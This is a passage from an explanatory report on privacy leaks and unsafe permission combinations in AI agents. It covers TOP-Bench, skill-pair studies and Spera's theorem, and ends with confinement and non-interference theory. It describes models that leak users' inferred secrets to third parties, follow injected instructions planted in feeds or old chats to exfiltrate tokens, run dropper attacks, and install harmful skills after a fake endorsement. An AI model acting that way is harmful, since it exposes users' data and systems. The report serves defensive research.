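An ordinary average would be 54.7, which makes the models look mediocre when they fail almost completely at one of the two jobs. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, as a few hypothetical results show:

| Tasks completed | Conclusion kept private | H-score |
|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 11.4% | 20.4 |
| 100% | 11.4% | 20.5 |
| 98.0% | 50% | 66.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

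Completing the last few tasks would barely raise the score, while stopping half of the leaks would more than triple it. A model that protected privacy by refusing every task would score zero.

These results come from models with reasoning turned off. The researchers also tested four of the six models with reasoning on. Those four still revealed the conclusion in 81.4% of their answers and in 82.4% of their reasoning traces, which some providers show to users. The 88.6% figure covers all six models, so comparing it with 81.4% doesn't show how much reasoning helps.

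### What the leakage rate does and doesn't measure

Every task in TOP-Bench contains a sensitive conclusion for the model to find, so 88.6% is not the share of everyday tasks in which an agent leaks something. Qiao and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate how often such leaks happen in real use. If one routine task in 1,000 offered such an inference, which is a guess, and agents stated it as often as they did in the test, there would be about nine leaks in every 10,000 tasks. That could still affect many people if millions used agents daily.

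The benchmark also measures only what the model puts in its answer, not who reads it, and leaves out tool calls and memory. The harm depends on the reader, since mentioning a user's apparent job search to the user would be tactless, but mentioning it to their manager could lose them a promotion.

Within those limits, the result looks fairly robust, because leakage stayed high when the researchers changed the set of tools, the surface cues in the tasks and how the models interacted with the tools. They did not test any of Anthropic's models, and models newer than GPT-5.4 are now available.

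### What prompting and retraining achieved

The simplest defence is to tell the model to be careful. Qiao and colleagues tried three safeguards that change only the prompt, and these raised the H-score on TOP-Bench by about 3.4 points on average. If a model started with an H-score of 20.4 and continued to complete 98% of its tasks, a gain of that size would cut leakage only from 88.6% to about 86.5%.

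Retraining worked better than the prompts. The researchers' method, TOP-Align, trains a model first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of answers in which one is preferable. On 500 new tasks kept out of the training data, it raised the H-score by 16.2 points over the original model, while the prompts raised it by an average of 5.0 points.

This is progress, but a model that rose 16.2 points from 20.4 would still leak in more than three-quarters of tasks if its completion rate stayed at 98%. The gain might also be smaller on requests from real users, because the new tasks belong to the same family as the old ones.

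Qiao and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training that rewards complete and helpful answers. Mentioning a connection between two records often helps the user, for example when a flight clashes with a meeting. But models have to learn that doing this is unwelcome in a report for someone else. More capable models will probably find more of these connections, though they may also get better at judging what a manager should read.

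### Why blocking injected instructions does not help

TOP-Bench contains no prompt injections for a defence to detect, because the user's request is benign, the tools work as advertised, and nobody has tampered with the data. xAI's Auto Review does not treat text from an email or a web page as a request from the user, which protects well against a malicious calendar invitation, but Mac's leak did not depend on anyone else's text.

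Rules that limit what an agent may do after reading untrusted content, such as the "Rule of Two", also don't prevent these leaks when all the content comes from the user's own accounts. Flow labels apply whether or not there is an attacker, but they can miss an inference if the recipient is allowed to see each piece of information behind it.

Checking the finished message is more promising. Before an agent sends an expense report, it or a second model could check whether the recipient needs each statement in it. A person could do the same, and would probably find it easier than Ruth would have. A sentence about a job search stands out in a list of restaurant bills, while "Leeds closes in March" looked like normal background for a meeting about haulage. But the person has to see the report before it is sent, and Mac's summary went out without his seeing it.

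Even a careful check can't prevent every leak. Suppose the assistant leaves out its conclusion and sends only what the form requires: the date, restaurant, amount and guest's name. A manager who knows that Jason M. recruits for a competitor can still reach the same conclusion. To prevent that, the user would have to leave the lunch off the report and pay for it themselves.

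## How often safe skills form unsafe pairs: two experiments from 2026

The leaks described so far are too few to show how often harmless-looking permissions become unsafe together. Two experiments from 2026 tried to measure this risk in agent skills. Skills suit the question because people install them from many authors, while registries and scanners mostly check them one at a time.

An earlier theorem by Spera established that agents that are safe separately can become unsafe when combined, but it doesn't show how often this happens. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) counted risky pairs in a public registry, then tested whether models would carry out an attack when given some of those pairs. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) built test cases to compare how agents behave with skills separately and together.

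### Eight capabilities and ten forbidden combinations

Wang and colleagues built SkillReact, a system that records which of eight capabilities each skill has. The capabilities are reading files, writing files, sending over the network, accepting network connections, reading environment variables (settings that sometimes include passwords), starting other programs, using credentials, and looking up information about the computer. Any outgoing request counts as sending, including a request to download something.

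The researchers then forbid ten combinations of these capabilities. The most common is reading files and sending data over the network. An expense tracker that only reads files follows this rule on its own, as does a productivity tool that only uses the network. An agent with both tools could read a bank statement and send it to a stranger.

| Forbidden combination | Capabilities | Pairs flagged | Valid, out of 20 audited |
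|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, send | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Use credentials, send | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Use credentials, read files, send | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Look up system information, send | 2,968 | 3 |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
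| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Send, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Use credentials, send, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

A skill counts as safe if its own capabilities don't include any of the ten combinations. This definition is narrow, so a skill that could overwrite all of a user's files would count as safe if it had no other capability.

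### From 1,520 skills to 47,075 flagged pairs

The count took four steps:

1. The researchers downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry.
2. Their scanner flagged 869 of them for containing a forbidden combination on their own, which left 651.
3. They paired each of the 651 with every other one, which gives 651 × 650 ÷ 2 = 211,575 pairs.
4. They added together the capabilities of each pair and checked the result against the ten combinations. It matched at least one of them in 47,075 pairs, or 22.25%.

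About six in ten of the 1,520 skills already had a forbidden combination on their own. The single Gmail scope that ChatGPT requests is similar, because it covers both reading and sending.

The scanner finds capabilities by matching text patterns in a skill's code and instructions. A web address in the code or a phrase such as "call an API" is enough to mark a skill as able to send data over the network. Even "no API keys needed" can count as evidence that a skill uses credentials. To check the labels, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label 50 of the skills separately and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.17. Agreement was highest for sending over the network, at 0.50, but was 0.03 for reading files. The most common forbidden combination depends on both capabilities.

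Wang and colleagues therefore treat 22.25% as the most their scanner could find, not as the share of pairs that are dangerous. That reading is right, although such a scanner can also miss capabilities that a skill's code expresses in an unfamiliar way.

The sample is also incomplete, because most downloads of the 5,128 skills listed in the registry failed. The researchers retried 286 logged failures and retrieved 269, so the original problem lay mostly in their own software, not in the skills. But the log covered only a small part of the roughly 3,600 missing skills, and nobody knows whether the rest resemble those in the sample.

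### Why 18.2% is not a share of pairs

The researchers audited 200 of the flags, 20 for each forbidden combination, to find out how many were valid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each gave a verdict, and then a human auditor decided. A flag was valid if both skills had the capabilities in question and the risk was plausible. The auditor accepted 39 of the 200. Weighting the ten combinations by how often they occur gives a validity rate of 18.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%.

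This percentage applies to hits, and one pair can produce several. Suppose one skill can read files and use credentials, and another can send data over the network. Together they match data exfiltration, credential theft and the lethal trifecta, so the pair produces three hits. The 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 hits.

The same share of valid hits can correspond to different shares of risky pairs. For example, if ten flagged pairs have 17 hits among them and three are valid, about 18% of the hits are valid. One pair in ten is risky if all three valid hits belong to the same pair, but three in ten are if each belongs to a different pair. The audit checked a sample of individual hits rather than every hit for each pair, so its results can't be used to distinguish these cases.

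To estimate how many pairs are valid, Wang and colleagues assume that either all of a pair's hits are valid or none are. They then multiply 18.2% by the 22.25% of pairs that the scanner flagged, which gives 4.05% of all 211,575 pairs, or about 8,600. The calculation also requires valid pairs to have about as many hits as the other flagged pairs. If valid pairs have more, the true share is lower.

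An upper limit on the number of risky pairs needs no such assumption. If 18.2% of the hits are valid, there are about 14,400 valid hits. Every risky pair must have at least one, so there can't be more than about 14,400 risky pairs, or 6.78% of the total. This limit depends on the 18.2% estimate, and would rise to about 10% at the top of that estimate's confidence interval.

The audit is the weakest part of the evidence. Data exfiltration accounts for 43% of all hits, but its validity rate is based on only 20 cases, two of them valid. Two more valid cases would have raised the overall validity rate from 18.2% to 22.5%. The only human auditor could also see both models' verdicts before deciding, and never overruled them on the 159 hits where they agreed. The models may have been right every time, but someone who has just read two matching verdicts is not an independent check on them, as the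 researchers acknowledge.

Even at a rate of 4%, someone who chose ten skills at random from the 651 would have nearly two risky pairs on average, because ten skills form 45 pairs. Real users don't choose at random, and the researchers had no data on which skills people install together.

### A stricter search that found two combinations

Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, got a very different result in October. They analysed 1,587 skills, enough to form about 1.26 million pairs, from 75 of the most popular GitHub repositories that contain skills. They confirmed two unsafe combinations.

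Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. For Wang and colleagues, two skills are a candidate if they have the right capabilities between them. Gandhi and colleagues also required evidence that one skill's output would reach the other in normal use and lead to something the user had not authorised. Both of their combinations need an attacker to write something that the agent reads:

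- One skill searches old conversations, and another posts to Slack. An attacker's instructions, saved in an old conversation, can make the agent post private information.
- One skill monitors news feeds, and another tests connections to online services. A web address planted in a feed can make the agent send an access token to the attacker.

There are almost certainly more than two risky pairs. The conversation reader and the Slack skill share no files, and neither calls the other. Only the agent's context connects them, and it would connect almost any skill that reads private data to almost any skill that sends messages. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how many unsafe combinations their scanner missed among these skills. They also could not run SkillReact for comparison, because its code was unavailable to them.

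Plausible estimates therefore range from a few unsafe pairs in a million to several in a hundred, depending mainly on how much evidence of a connection one requires.

### Which models carried out the attack

A risky pair does no harm until an agent uses it, so in the second stage of their experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether models would carry out a "dropper", an attack that downloads a program and runs it. They ran Claude models in Claude Code with permission checks turned off, put the text of two real skills in the prompt, and directly asked the models to download and run a program. They recorded the commands the models issued, whether or not the download succeeded.

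Their first tests used 13 pairs that all included a popular skill for Apple Notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued commands for the attack in all 39 trials, and in 36 it issued commands for both the download and the execution. The researchers then repeated the test on three of the pairs in a cleaner setup, with nine trials for each model. They also sent the request to six models from other developers, but these had no tools and could only reply in writing.

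| Model | Full attack | Download only | Refused | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Commands |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 8 | 1 | Commands |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Commands |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 9 | 0 | 0 | Written replies |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 9 | 0 | 0 | Written replies |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 9 | 0 | 0 | Written replies |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 8 | 0 | 1 | Written replies |
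| GLM-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | Written replies |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 1 | 7 | Written replies |

With the same skills and request, the outcome ranged from complete compliance to complete refusal. These Claude models predate Opus 5, and newer ones may behave differently.

How often a model attempts a forbidden action also depends on how the task is presented. In a separate set of 81 trials, the researchers gave Claude models short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills. Sonnet 4.6 attempted a forbidden action in 10 of 27 trials, and Haiku did so in 4 of 27. Sonnet made no attempts in 80 trials that used the text of real skills. No model followed instructions hidden in other content in the 27 trials that tested this.

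### Compliance was highest with no skills at all

These trials can't show that the pair of skills caused the attack, because every prompt also contained a request for it. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they changed only the skills in the prompt and tested the six models from other developers three times each.

| Skills in the prompt | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
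| None | 17 of 18 |
| The Apple Notes skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Its partner only | 11 of 18 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The pair that forms a dropper | 11 of 18 |

Compliance was highest with no skills and no higher with the dropper pair than with an unrelated pair, which is evidence against the combination making models more likely to attack. The experiment doesn't explain why adding skills lowered compliance. Perhaps a request to download and run a program looks odder next to instructions for taking notes.

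Wang and colleagues conclude that a combination of skills determines what an agent can reach, and the model determines whether the agent uses that access. This weakens any claim that an unsafe pair causes harm by itself. The pair still matters because an agent with no way to send anything can't leak a file, even if its model follows every instruction. Once the pair is installed, the user's safety depends on how the model uses it.

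The trials support the part about the model better than the part about reach. The Claude models in the main tests had access to a command line, which can download, save and run a program without any skills, so the skills added nothing the attack needed. The evidence for reach is the count of capabilities and the fact that an agent needs a channel to send data through.

The control also left out the Claude models, so it doesn't show whether Haiku would have complied as readily without the skills. Unlike Ruth's request for a meeting, the control's request was openly dangerous, which gives a cautious model a reason to refuse.

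### SCR-Bench: when one skill supplies the target

Xie and colleagues tested requests more like Ruth's. Their benchmark, SCR-Bench, covers three ways one skill can affect what an agent does with another. One skill may supply the target for another's action, describe another skill as trustworthy, or contain advice that the agent treats as approval. The tests run in simulated environments, so a permission change or an installation affects only mock data.

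In the tests where one skill supplies a target to another, the first can search but not change anything, and the second can act on whatever it is given. For example, the first might find a confidential folder and the second might change who can open it. The researchers wrote 150 cases, covering access permissions, reports, devices, network settings and scheduled tasks, and ran each five times on nine models. A trial counted as harmful only if the agent used the second skill on the target the first had found.

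| Skills and instructions | Harmful outcomes, average |
|---|---|
| Control | 0% |
| Only the skill that finds targets | 0% |
| Only the skill that acts | 1.4% |
| Both, neutral instructions | 33.6% |
| Both, explicit instructions | 35.9% |

The neutral instructions describe an ordinary task and don't tell the agent to connect the skills. The explicit ones tell it to use one skill to find a target and then the other to act on it. On average, the explicit instructions added only 2.3 percentage points. Most models that connected the skills when told to also did so without being told, which is a concern for everyday use. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the main exception, with its rate rising from 30.0% under neutral instructions to 41.9% under explicit ones.

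Claude Opus 4.5 had a harmful outcome rate of 0% with neutral instructions and 0.7% with explicit ones. The explicit instructions pointed out how the skills fit together, so its low score can't simply be due to failing to notice this. DeepSeek-V4 scored 91.5% and 92.5%, so an average of 33.6% describes neither model well.

The near-zero results are not very surprising, because a trial with one skill was almost bound to score zero. The scoring rule required both a discovery and an action, and a skill that can only look for things can't change anything. The comparison shows that harm in these cases needs both skills, but the researchers designed the cases that way. The informative result is how often models connected the discovery to the action when they had both skills.

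The scoring rule also can't distinguish a harmful connection from a useful one. It counts finding something and then acting on it as harm because the researchers wrote the cases that way. Many of the cases involve unwanted changes to a system rather than leaks, so 33.6% is not the rate at which agents disclose private data.

### When one skill vouches for another

The second set of tests measured how often an agent would install a harmful skill. In the control condition, the agent received only the request to install it. In the other condition, another skill that appeared to carry out security reviews first endorsed the harmful skill. Each of five models made 401 decisions in each condition. On average, the endorsement raised the installation rate from 1.1% to 83.9%.

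An agent is right to consider a security review, as a person would, but it makes a mistake if it treats any text that looks like a review as coming from a reviewer the user trusts. The agent would need to know who wrote the review skill and whether the user relies on it, and it can't establish either from the text of an endorsement.

The phrase "benign in isolation" describes this result less well than it describes the tests of supplying a target. A review skill that endorses harmful software is either faulty or dishonest, even if it never touches a file. A reviewer who tested the skill on known malware might discover this without considering any other skill. The experiment also didn't include negative or undecided reviews, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the favourable verdict and how much from the presence of a review.

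### When advice becomes approval

The third set contains 118 decisions about risky requests, in areas such as finance, privacy and personnel. Ten models decided whether to approve them, with different material in front of them:

| What the model saw first | Risky requests approved, average |
|---|---|
| Unrelated material | 15.7% |
| An ordinary description of the related task | 27.0% |
| Strong advice from another skill, without formal approval | 34.0% |

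Xie and colleagues highlight the rise from 15.7% to 27.0%, a relative increase of 72%. This is a warning about how easily context sways a model, but it is weak evidence about the effect of combining skills, because the 27.0% condition involved no advice from another skill. The further rise from 27.0% to 34.0% is a better measure of what a second skill adds.

The effect looks smaller still in an additional test on 52 of the cases, in which another skill reported plain findings without recommending anything. Models then approved 18.4% of the risky requests, compared with 14.6% after unrelated material, 35.1% after the ordinary task description, and 39.6% after strong advice.

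Models again differed greatly. Kimi-K2 approved 47.3% of risky requests after unrelated material and 88.4% after strong advice, while GPT-5.4's approval rate fell slightly, from 9.5% to 7.3%.

Five models took part in all three sets of tests, and doing well in one was no guarantee of doing well in another:

| Model | Acted on a supplied target (neutral instructions) | Installed an endorsed harmful skill | Approved a risky request after strong advice |
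|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% |

Opus 4.5 never acted on a supplied target, but it installed the endorsed skill every time. The model decides whether to use a combination, but information from one skill can change that decision, so a company can't test a model once and assume it will be as cautious with skills its staff install later.

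The researchers could make these comparisons because the simulated environments let them check exactly what had changed. But those environments left out the company policies and clutter of a real system. The constructed cases may also be easier to recognise than real ones. Gandhi and colleagues report that their scanner flagged 665 of the benchmark's 668 risky sets of skills.

### Isolation, and sets larger than two

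Wang and colleagues assume that an agent can use every installed skill in one session, with no isolation between them. They call this a worst case, but it is plausible because coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex let skills exchange data through files and the agent's context. Gandhi and colleagues make a similar assumption, and point out that a skill's author lists the tools it uses, but the list does not stop the skill from using others.

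Barriers can still be useful in agents, but neither the count of pairs nor the dropper trials measured what they would prevent. Gandhi and colleagues recommend one for their Slack example. The original skill posts messages through the command line, so a user who has approved all commands has also approved all messages. Slack has published a replacement that sends messages through a separate tool, so the user can require approval for each message and still let other commands run freely.

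Both experiments also concentrate on pairs, although many people install more than two skills. In *SkillFuzz*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested sets of up to five skills from a library of 196. They had a model plan a task with and without the skills and measured how much the plan changed. Severe changes became more common with every skill added. With five skills, 66.5% of plans changed severely, about 14 times the share with one. A search had picked these sets as likely to cause trouble, so random sets would probably change plans severely less often.

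A changed plan can be harmless. In one case, the user asked the agent to edit a PDF, and the agent also planned to make an audio version. But when Hu and colleagues then ran the 98 sets that looked riskiest, the side effect they had predicted appeared in 80.6% of them.

One example resembles the leaks that happen without an attacker. An agent with four skills for handling speech was asked to remove the silences from a video. It planned to send the audio to an outside transcription service, although nobody had asked for a transcript. One of the four skills was for using that service, so someone reviewing it alone might have noticed that it could send recordings out, but would have had less reason to expect the agent to use it for cutting silences.

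## Why approving permissions one at a time cannot settle safety

Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. Spera (2026) proves this for AI agents in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using an example with only three elements. The proof doesn't depend on measuring how often safe skills form unsafe pairs, and estimates of that frequency vary widely.

### Spera's theorem

Spera describes an agent by its capabilities and by rules for how some capabilities lead to others. A rule applies only when the agent has all of the rule's preconditions, and the agent then gains all of its results. Some capabilities are forbidden.

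The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach from A. More exactly, it is the smallest set containing A to which no rule can add anything. We can compute it by starting with A and adding the results of every rule whose preconditions are present, repeating until nothing changes. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

Spera illustrates closure with an assistant that books a trip to Paris. It has two capabilities at the start, understanding the traveller's request and reading the traveller's profile:

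1. Understanding the request lets it search for flights, hotels and visa rules.
2. The flight and hotel searches, together with the profile, let it find the best price.
3. The price lets it book a hotel. The price and the visa check together let it book a flight.
4. The bookings let it issue an itinerary, quote for insurance and recommend local activities.
5. The flight, the hotel and the insurance together let it offer a discounted package.

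The assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the profile, and reaches 12 from them. If it could only understand the request, it would reach four, because finding a price also requires the profile. If it could only read the profile, it would reach nothing else.

The theorem is that two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union. Spera's proof leaves the capabilities abstract, but it applies to Ruth's assistant. Let u₁ be reading her email, u₂ be creating events with outside guests, and f be the forbidden outcome, disclosing private email to an outsider. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together lead to f.

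| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | {u₁} | Yes |
| {u₂} | {u₂} | Yes |
| {u₁, u₂} | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

The proof depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything an agent could reach would trace back to a single starting capability, and cl(A ∪ B) would equal cl(A) ∪ cl(B). Reviewing permissions separately would then be completely reliable. Separate review is still reliable for a permission that is dangerous alone, such as the Gmail scope that covers both reading and sending.

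Spera admits that the counterexample is "intentionally minimal" and that the phenomenon is not a new mathematical observation. Logicians knew of the same behaviour in systems of if-then rules by 1976, and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges, such as the one in Hardy's compiler, for decades. Spera claims novelty for the formal treatment of agents.

Spera searched 900 task records from two public benchmarks to see how common rules with several preconditions are, and found that 42.6% of the records contained at least one step that needed several preconditions at once. Most of these steps are presumably harmless, such as booking a flight after checking the price and the visa, and Spera doesn't present them as safety failures. But they suggest that such rules are common in agents' work.

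The model depends on someone knowing the rules. Before EchoLeak, a reviewer of Microsoft 365 Copilot would probably not have written down the rule that displaying an answer can send data to a stranger's server. Without that rule, the closure contains nothing forbidden, so Copilot counts as safe.

### What a fixed list has to give up

A per-permission policy sorts permissions into allowed and denied, and an agent may end up with all the allowed ones.

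A policy that approves or denies each permission separately is safe exactly when it denies at least one member of every unsafe set of permissions. Otherwise, an agent can collect every member of some unsafe set, each with proper approval.

Suppose a company is considering four permissions: reading email, reading files, creating events with guests, and opening web addresses. Each reading permission is unsafe with each outward one:

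| | Create events with guests | Open web addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Read email** | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| **Read files** | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If the company allows agents to read email or files, it must deny both outward permissions. So it must deny either both kinds of reading or both outward permissions. Denying one of each would still leave an unsafe pair. For example, denying email and web addresses would leave files and events.

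The four permissions form 16 possible sets, including the empty one, and seven of these are safe. Four contain no outward permission and four contain no reading permission, with the empty set counted in both groups. A list that denies the outward permissions allows only four of the seven. It rules out a safe agent that books meetings and browses the web without access to anything private. A policy that approved or denied whole sets could allow all seven.

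The company could instead write a separate list for each agent, so that one agent reads and another schedules. This can work well, but the protection comes from judging which permissions are safe to combine. Separate lists also fail if the agents can pass data to each other. Spera proves that a group of agents is safe exactly when their pooled capabilities contain no unsafe set. Shane Mac's two bots had separate jobs, but together they could publish his balances.

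A user who approves permissions one at a time might remember the earlier ones and refuse a permission that would complete a dangerous combination. That user would also be applying a policy on combinations, but with only their memory as a record of what the agent already holds.

### Twenty permissions and a million sets

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of permissions:

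| | With 20 permissions | With 21 permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 190 | 210 |
| Triples | 1,140 | 1,330 |
| All sets, including the empty one | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 |

Twenty permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Since each permission can be in a set or out of it, there are 2²⁰ sets in all, about a million, and every new permission doubles the total. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need a little over three hours for the pairs, 19 hours for the triples, and about two years without a break for all the sets.

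Reviewers don't have to check every combination of permissions, because every subset of a safe set is safe. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) restates this property for readers who know the database language Datalog. If all 20 permissions are safe together, one check of the full set shows that every combination is safe. If they aren't, reviewers need to find only the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe when any single permission is removed. For example, each of the three triples that SkillReact forbids contains a pair it also forbids, so the triples aren't minimal and forbidding them rules out nothing more.

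Even checking every pair of permissions can miss a leak. Suppose a bank's telephone line gives account access to any caller who knows the customer's date of birth, account number and latest payment. If an agent can get each fact only from a different service, it needs access to all three services to get into the account, so a reviewer who checked them two at a time would find nothing wrong.

A computer can recognise a minimal unsafe set quickly. The time it needs to compute one closure grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. A set of ten permissions is minimal and unsafe if the closure of all ten contains something forbidden and the closure of the remaining nine is safe whichever permission is left out. Smaller sets need no test because each lies inside one of those sets of nine, so the whole test takes 11 closures.

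Spera classifies this task as coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. That appears to be a mistake, since the 11-closure test follows from Spera's own definitions.

Listing every minimal unsafe set can be much harder because there may be so many. Suppose the bank asks for ten facts and the agent can get each one from either of two services, for 20 permissions in all. A minimal unsafe set contains one permission for each fact, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. With 20 facts and 40 permissions, there are more than a million. This is a problem for a company that wants to publish all its forbidden combinations in advance, but checking whether one agent's permissions are safe together requires computing only one closure.

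Removing a permission never lets an agent do more, but it can change what the agent chooses to do. For example, PixelLeak might not have happened if the coding agents had been able to attach screenshots privately.

### When agents can change the permissions

Closure is easy to compute partly because Spera's model has a fixed list of capabilities. Real agents can create repositories, files and sharing links, and some can change who has access to them. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies systems in which access rights change like this.

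The model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might access, and rights such as "read" in the cells. Commands check that certain rights are present, then add or remove rights, or create or delete rows and columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a particular right in a cell that did not have it before.

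Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every such system. They showed how to make the table imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. Each row stands for one cell of the machine's memory, and the rights record what that cell holds. A certain right leaks exactly when the program reaches its final state. An algorithm that always decided safety could therefore decide whether any given program will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do.

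The result is often easy to overstate, because it changes with the kind of system:

| Commands allowed | Can an algorithm always decide safety? |
|---|---|
| Any commands in the model | No |
| Only commands that make a single change | Yes |
| No commands that create users or files | Yes, but it may take impractically long |

Harrison and colleagues thought the single-change systems were too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the 1976 paper's proof of how hard those systems are to analyse (*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*).

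Someone can still prove that a particular company's setup is safe. Harrison and colleagues pointed this out, and thought their result should not discourage people who verify operating systems. The result means that no single tool can give a correct answer for every setup, so a tool has to cover only some setups or sometimes return "unknown".

Their question is also about who can obtain a right, not where data goes. Owen never gained the right to read the finance director's email, but he learned what was in it because Ruth's agent, which had that right, told him.

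### The same call can be proper or a leak

Suppose a company knew every rule and could judge any set of permissions perfectly. It still could not tell Ruth's good invitations from her bad ones:

| Text in the event | Sent to Owen | Sent to the finance director | Sent to a rival haulier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The contract runs until June" | Proper | Proper | Leak |
| "Leeds closes in March" | Leak | Proper | Leak |

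The agent has the same permissions in all six cases and makes the same kind of call. A policy based only on permissions must therefore treat all six alike. Allowing them permits three leaks, and refusing them blocks three proper invitations.

Refusing unsafe combinations of permissions rules out more useful work as agents gain abilities. Suppose an agent platform has 12 reading permissions and eight outward ones, and every reading permission is unsafe with every outward one. A set of permissions is then safe only if it has no outward permission (2¹² sets) or no reading permission (2⁸ sets). The empty set belongs to both groups, so 4,351 of the 1,048,576 possible sets are safe, or about 0.4%. None of them allows an agent to read something private and then tell anyone about it, which is much of what people want an assistant for.

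### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem is older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program has to read the data to do its job. Access controls can keep it away from everything else, but they don't stop it from passing on what it was allowed to read. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

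He also noticed that the victim may never find out, because a service can leak data while doing its job perfectly, without the wrong results that would reveal a badly done job.

An agent is in the same position as the service. Lampson was thinking of a service that secretly reports to its owner, while nobody had made Ruth's agent work against her. But he wanted confinement to work for any program, so a solution would cover mistakes as well as attacks.

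Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds, and each has a counterpart among the agent leaks:

| Kind of channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the service's owner can read | A public repository |
| Legitimate | The bill, which the owner has to see | The invitation that Ruth asked for |
| Covert, meaning never intended to carry information | Changes in how heavily the service loads the computer | The order in which Claude opened links on Ayush Paul's website |

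The bill is the closest match to Ruth's case, because the customer knows about it and wants it sent. If it can show any of 1,024 amounts, it carries ten bits of information, enough to pick out one person from 1,024. Lampson thought that a suitably restricted form of bill could limit the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. An event's description can carry much more, because it has room for whole paragraphs.

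In another of his examples, the service needs only permission to read files. Some systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The service opens a file to signal 1 and leaves it closed to signal 0. The service's owner then tries to write to the file, and if the attempt fails, the bit is 1. With two more files to signal "ready" and "received", the service can send a message of any length, one bit at a time. Paul's attack on Claude's web-reading tool relied on a similar weakness 53 years later.

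Lampson's simplest rule for confinement, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. He called it impractical, and an agent under such a rule would have no tools. A looser rule lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. For an agent, every connector and every other agent it can message would have to be trusted or confined.

His rule for legitimate and covert channels, "masking", is that the customer determines everything that goes into them. For example, a customer can work out a bill in advance from published prices, and the service can turn down the job if it disagrees. Ruth could have masked her invitation and kept the closure secret by writing the text herself, but she wanted help with the text.

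Lampson also suggested the easier option of accepting some leakage and limiting the amount. This works for a large database that would take years to leak through a slow channel. It would not have helped Ruth much, because one bit is enough to reveal whether the Leeds warehouse is closing.

All these rules require someone to find the channels first. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

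### Non-interference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined a property called non-interference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. This defines the absence of a leak by its effect, without listing the ways a leak might happen.

Their definition treats a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Let w be any history of commands, and let w − G be the same history with every command from group G removed. In slightly simplified notation, G does not interfere with a second group, H, if

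output(w, u) = output(w − G, u)

for every history w and every user u in H.

In Ruth's case, G is the finance director and H is Owen. In the real history, the director writes to Ruth about the closure, Ruth asks for a meeting, and Owen receives an invitation that mentions the closure. In the history without the director's message, Ruth makes the same request, but Owen's invitation mentions only the contract. Owen sees different things in the two histories, so the director's message interfered with what he saw.

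The test compares outcomes, so it works however the information travels. It would detect a leak through a summary that shares no words with the original. It would also detect a leak through the order in which an agent opens links, if the model of the system includes the website's owner as a user and the page requests as output. The test would miss EchoLeak if the model left out the attacker's server.

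The definition is much too strict for everyday assistants. Suppose Ruth has a private medical appointment on Thursday at ten, so her agent offers Owen eleven o'clock instead. The appointment has changed what Owen sees, which counts as interference, even though he learns only that Ruth prefers eleven. To satisfy the definition, the agent would have to ignore her appointment and double-book her. Practical systems therefore need controlled exceptions, which the systems that track data flows try to provide.

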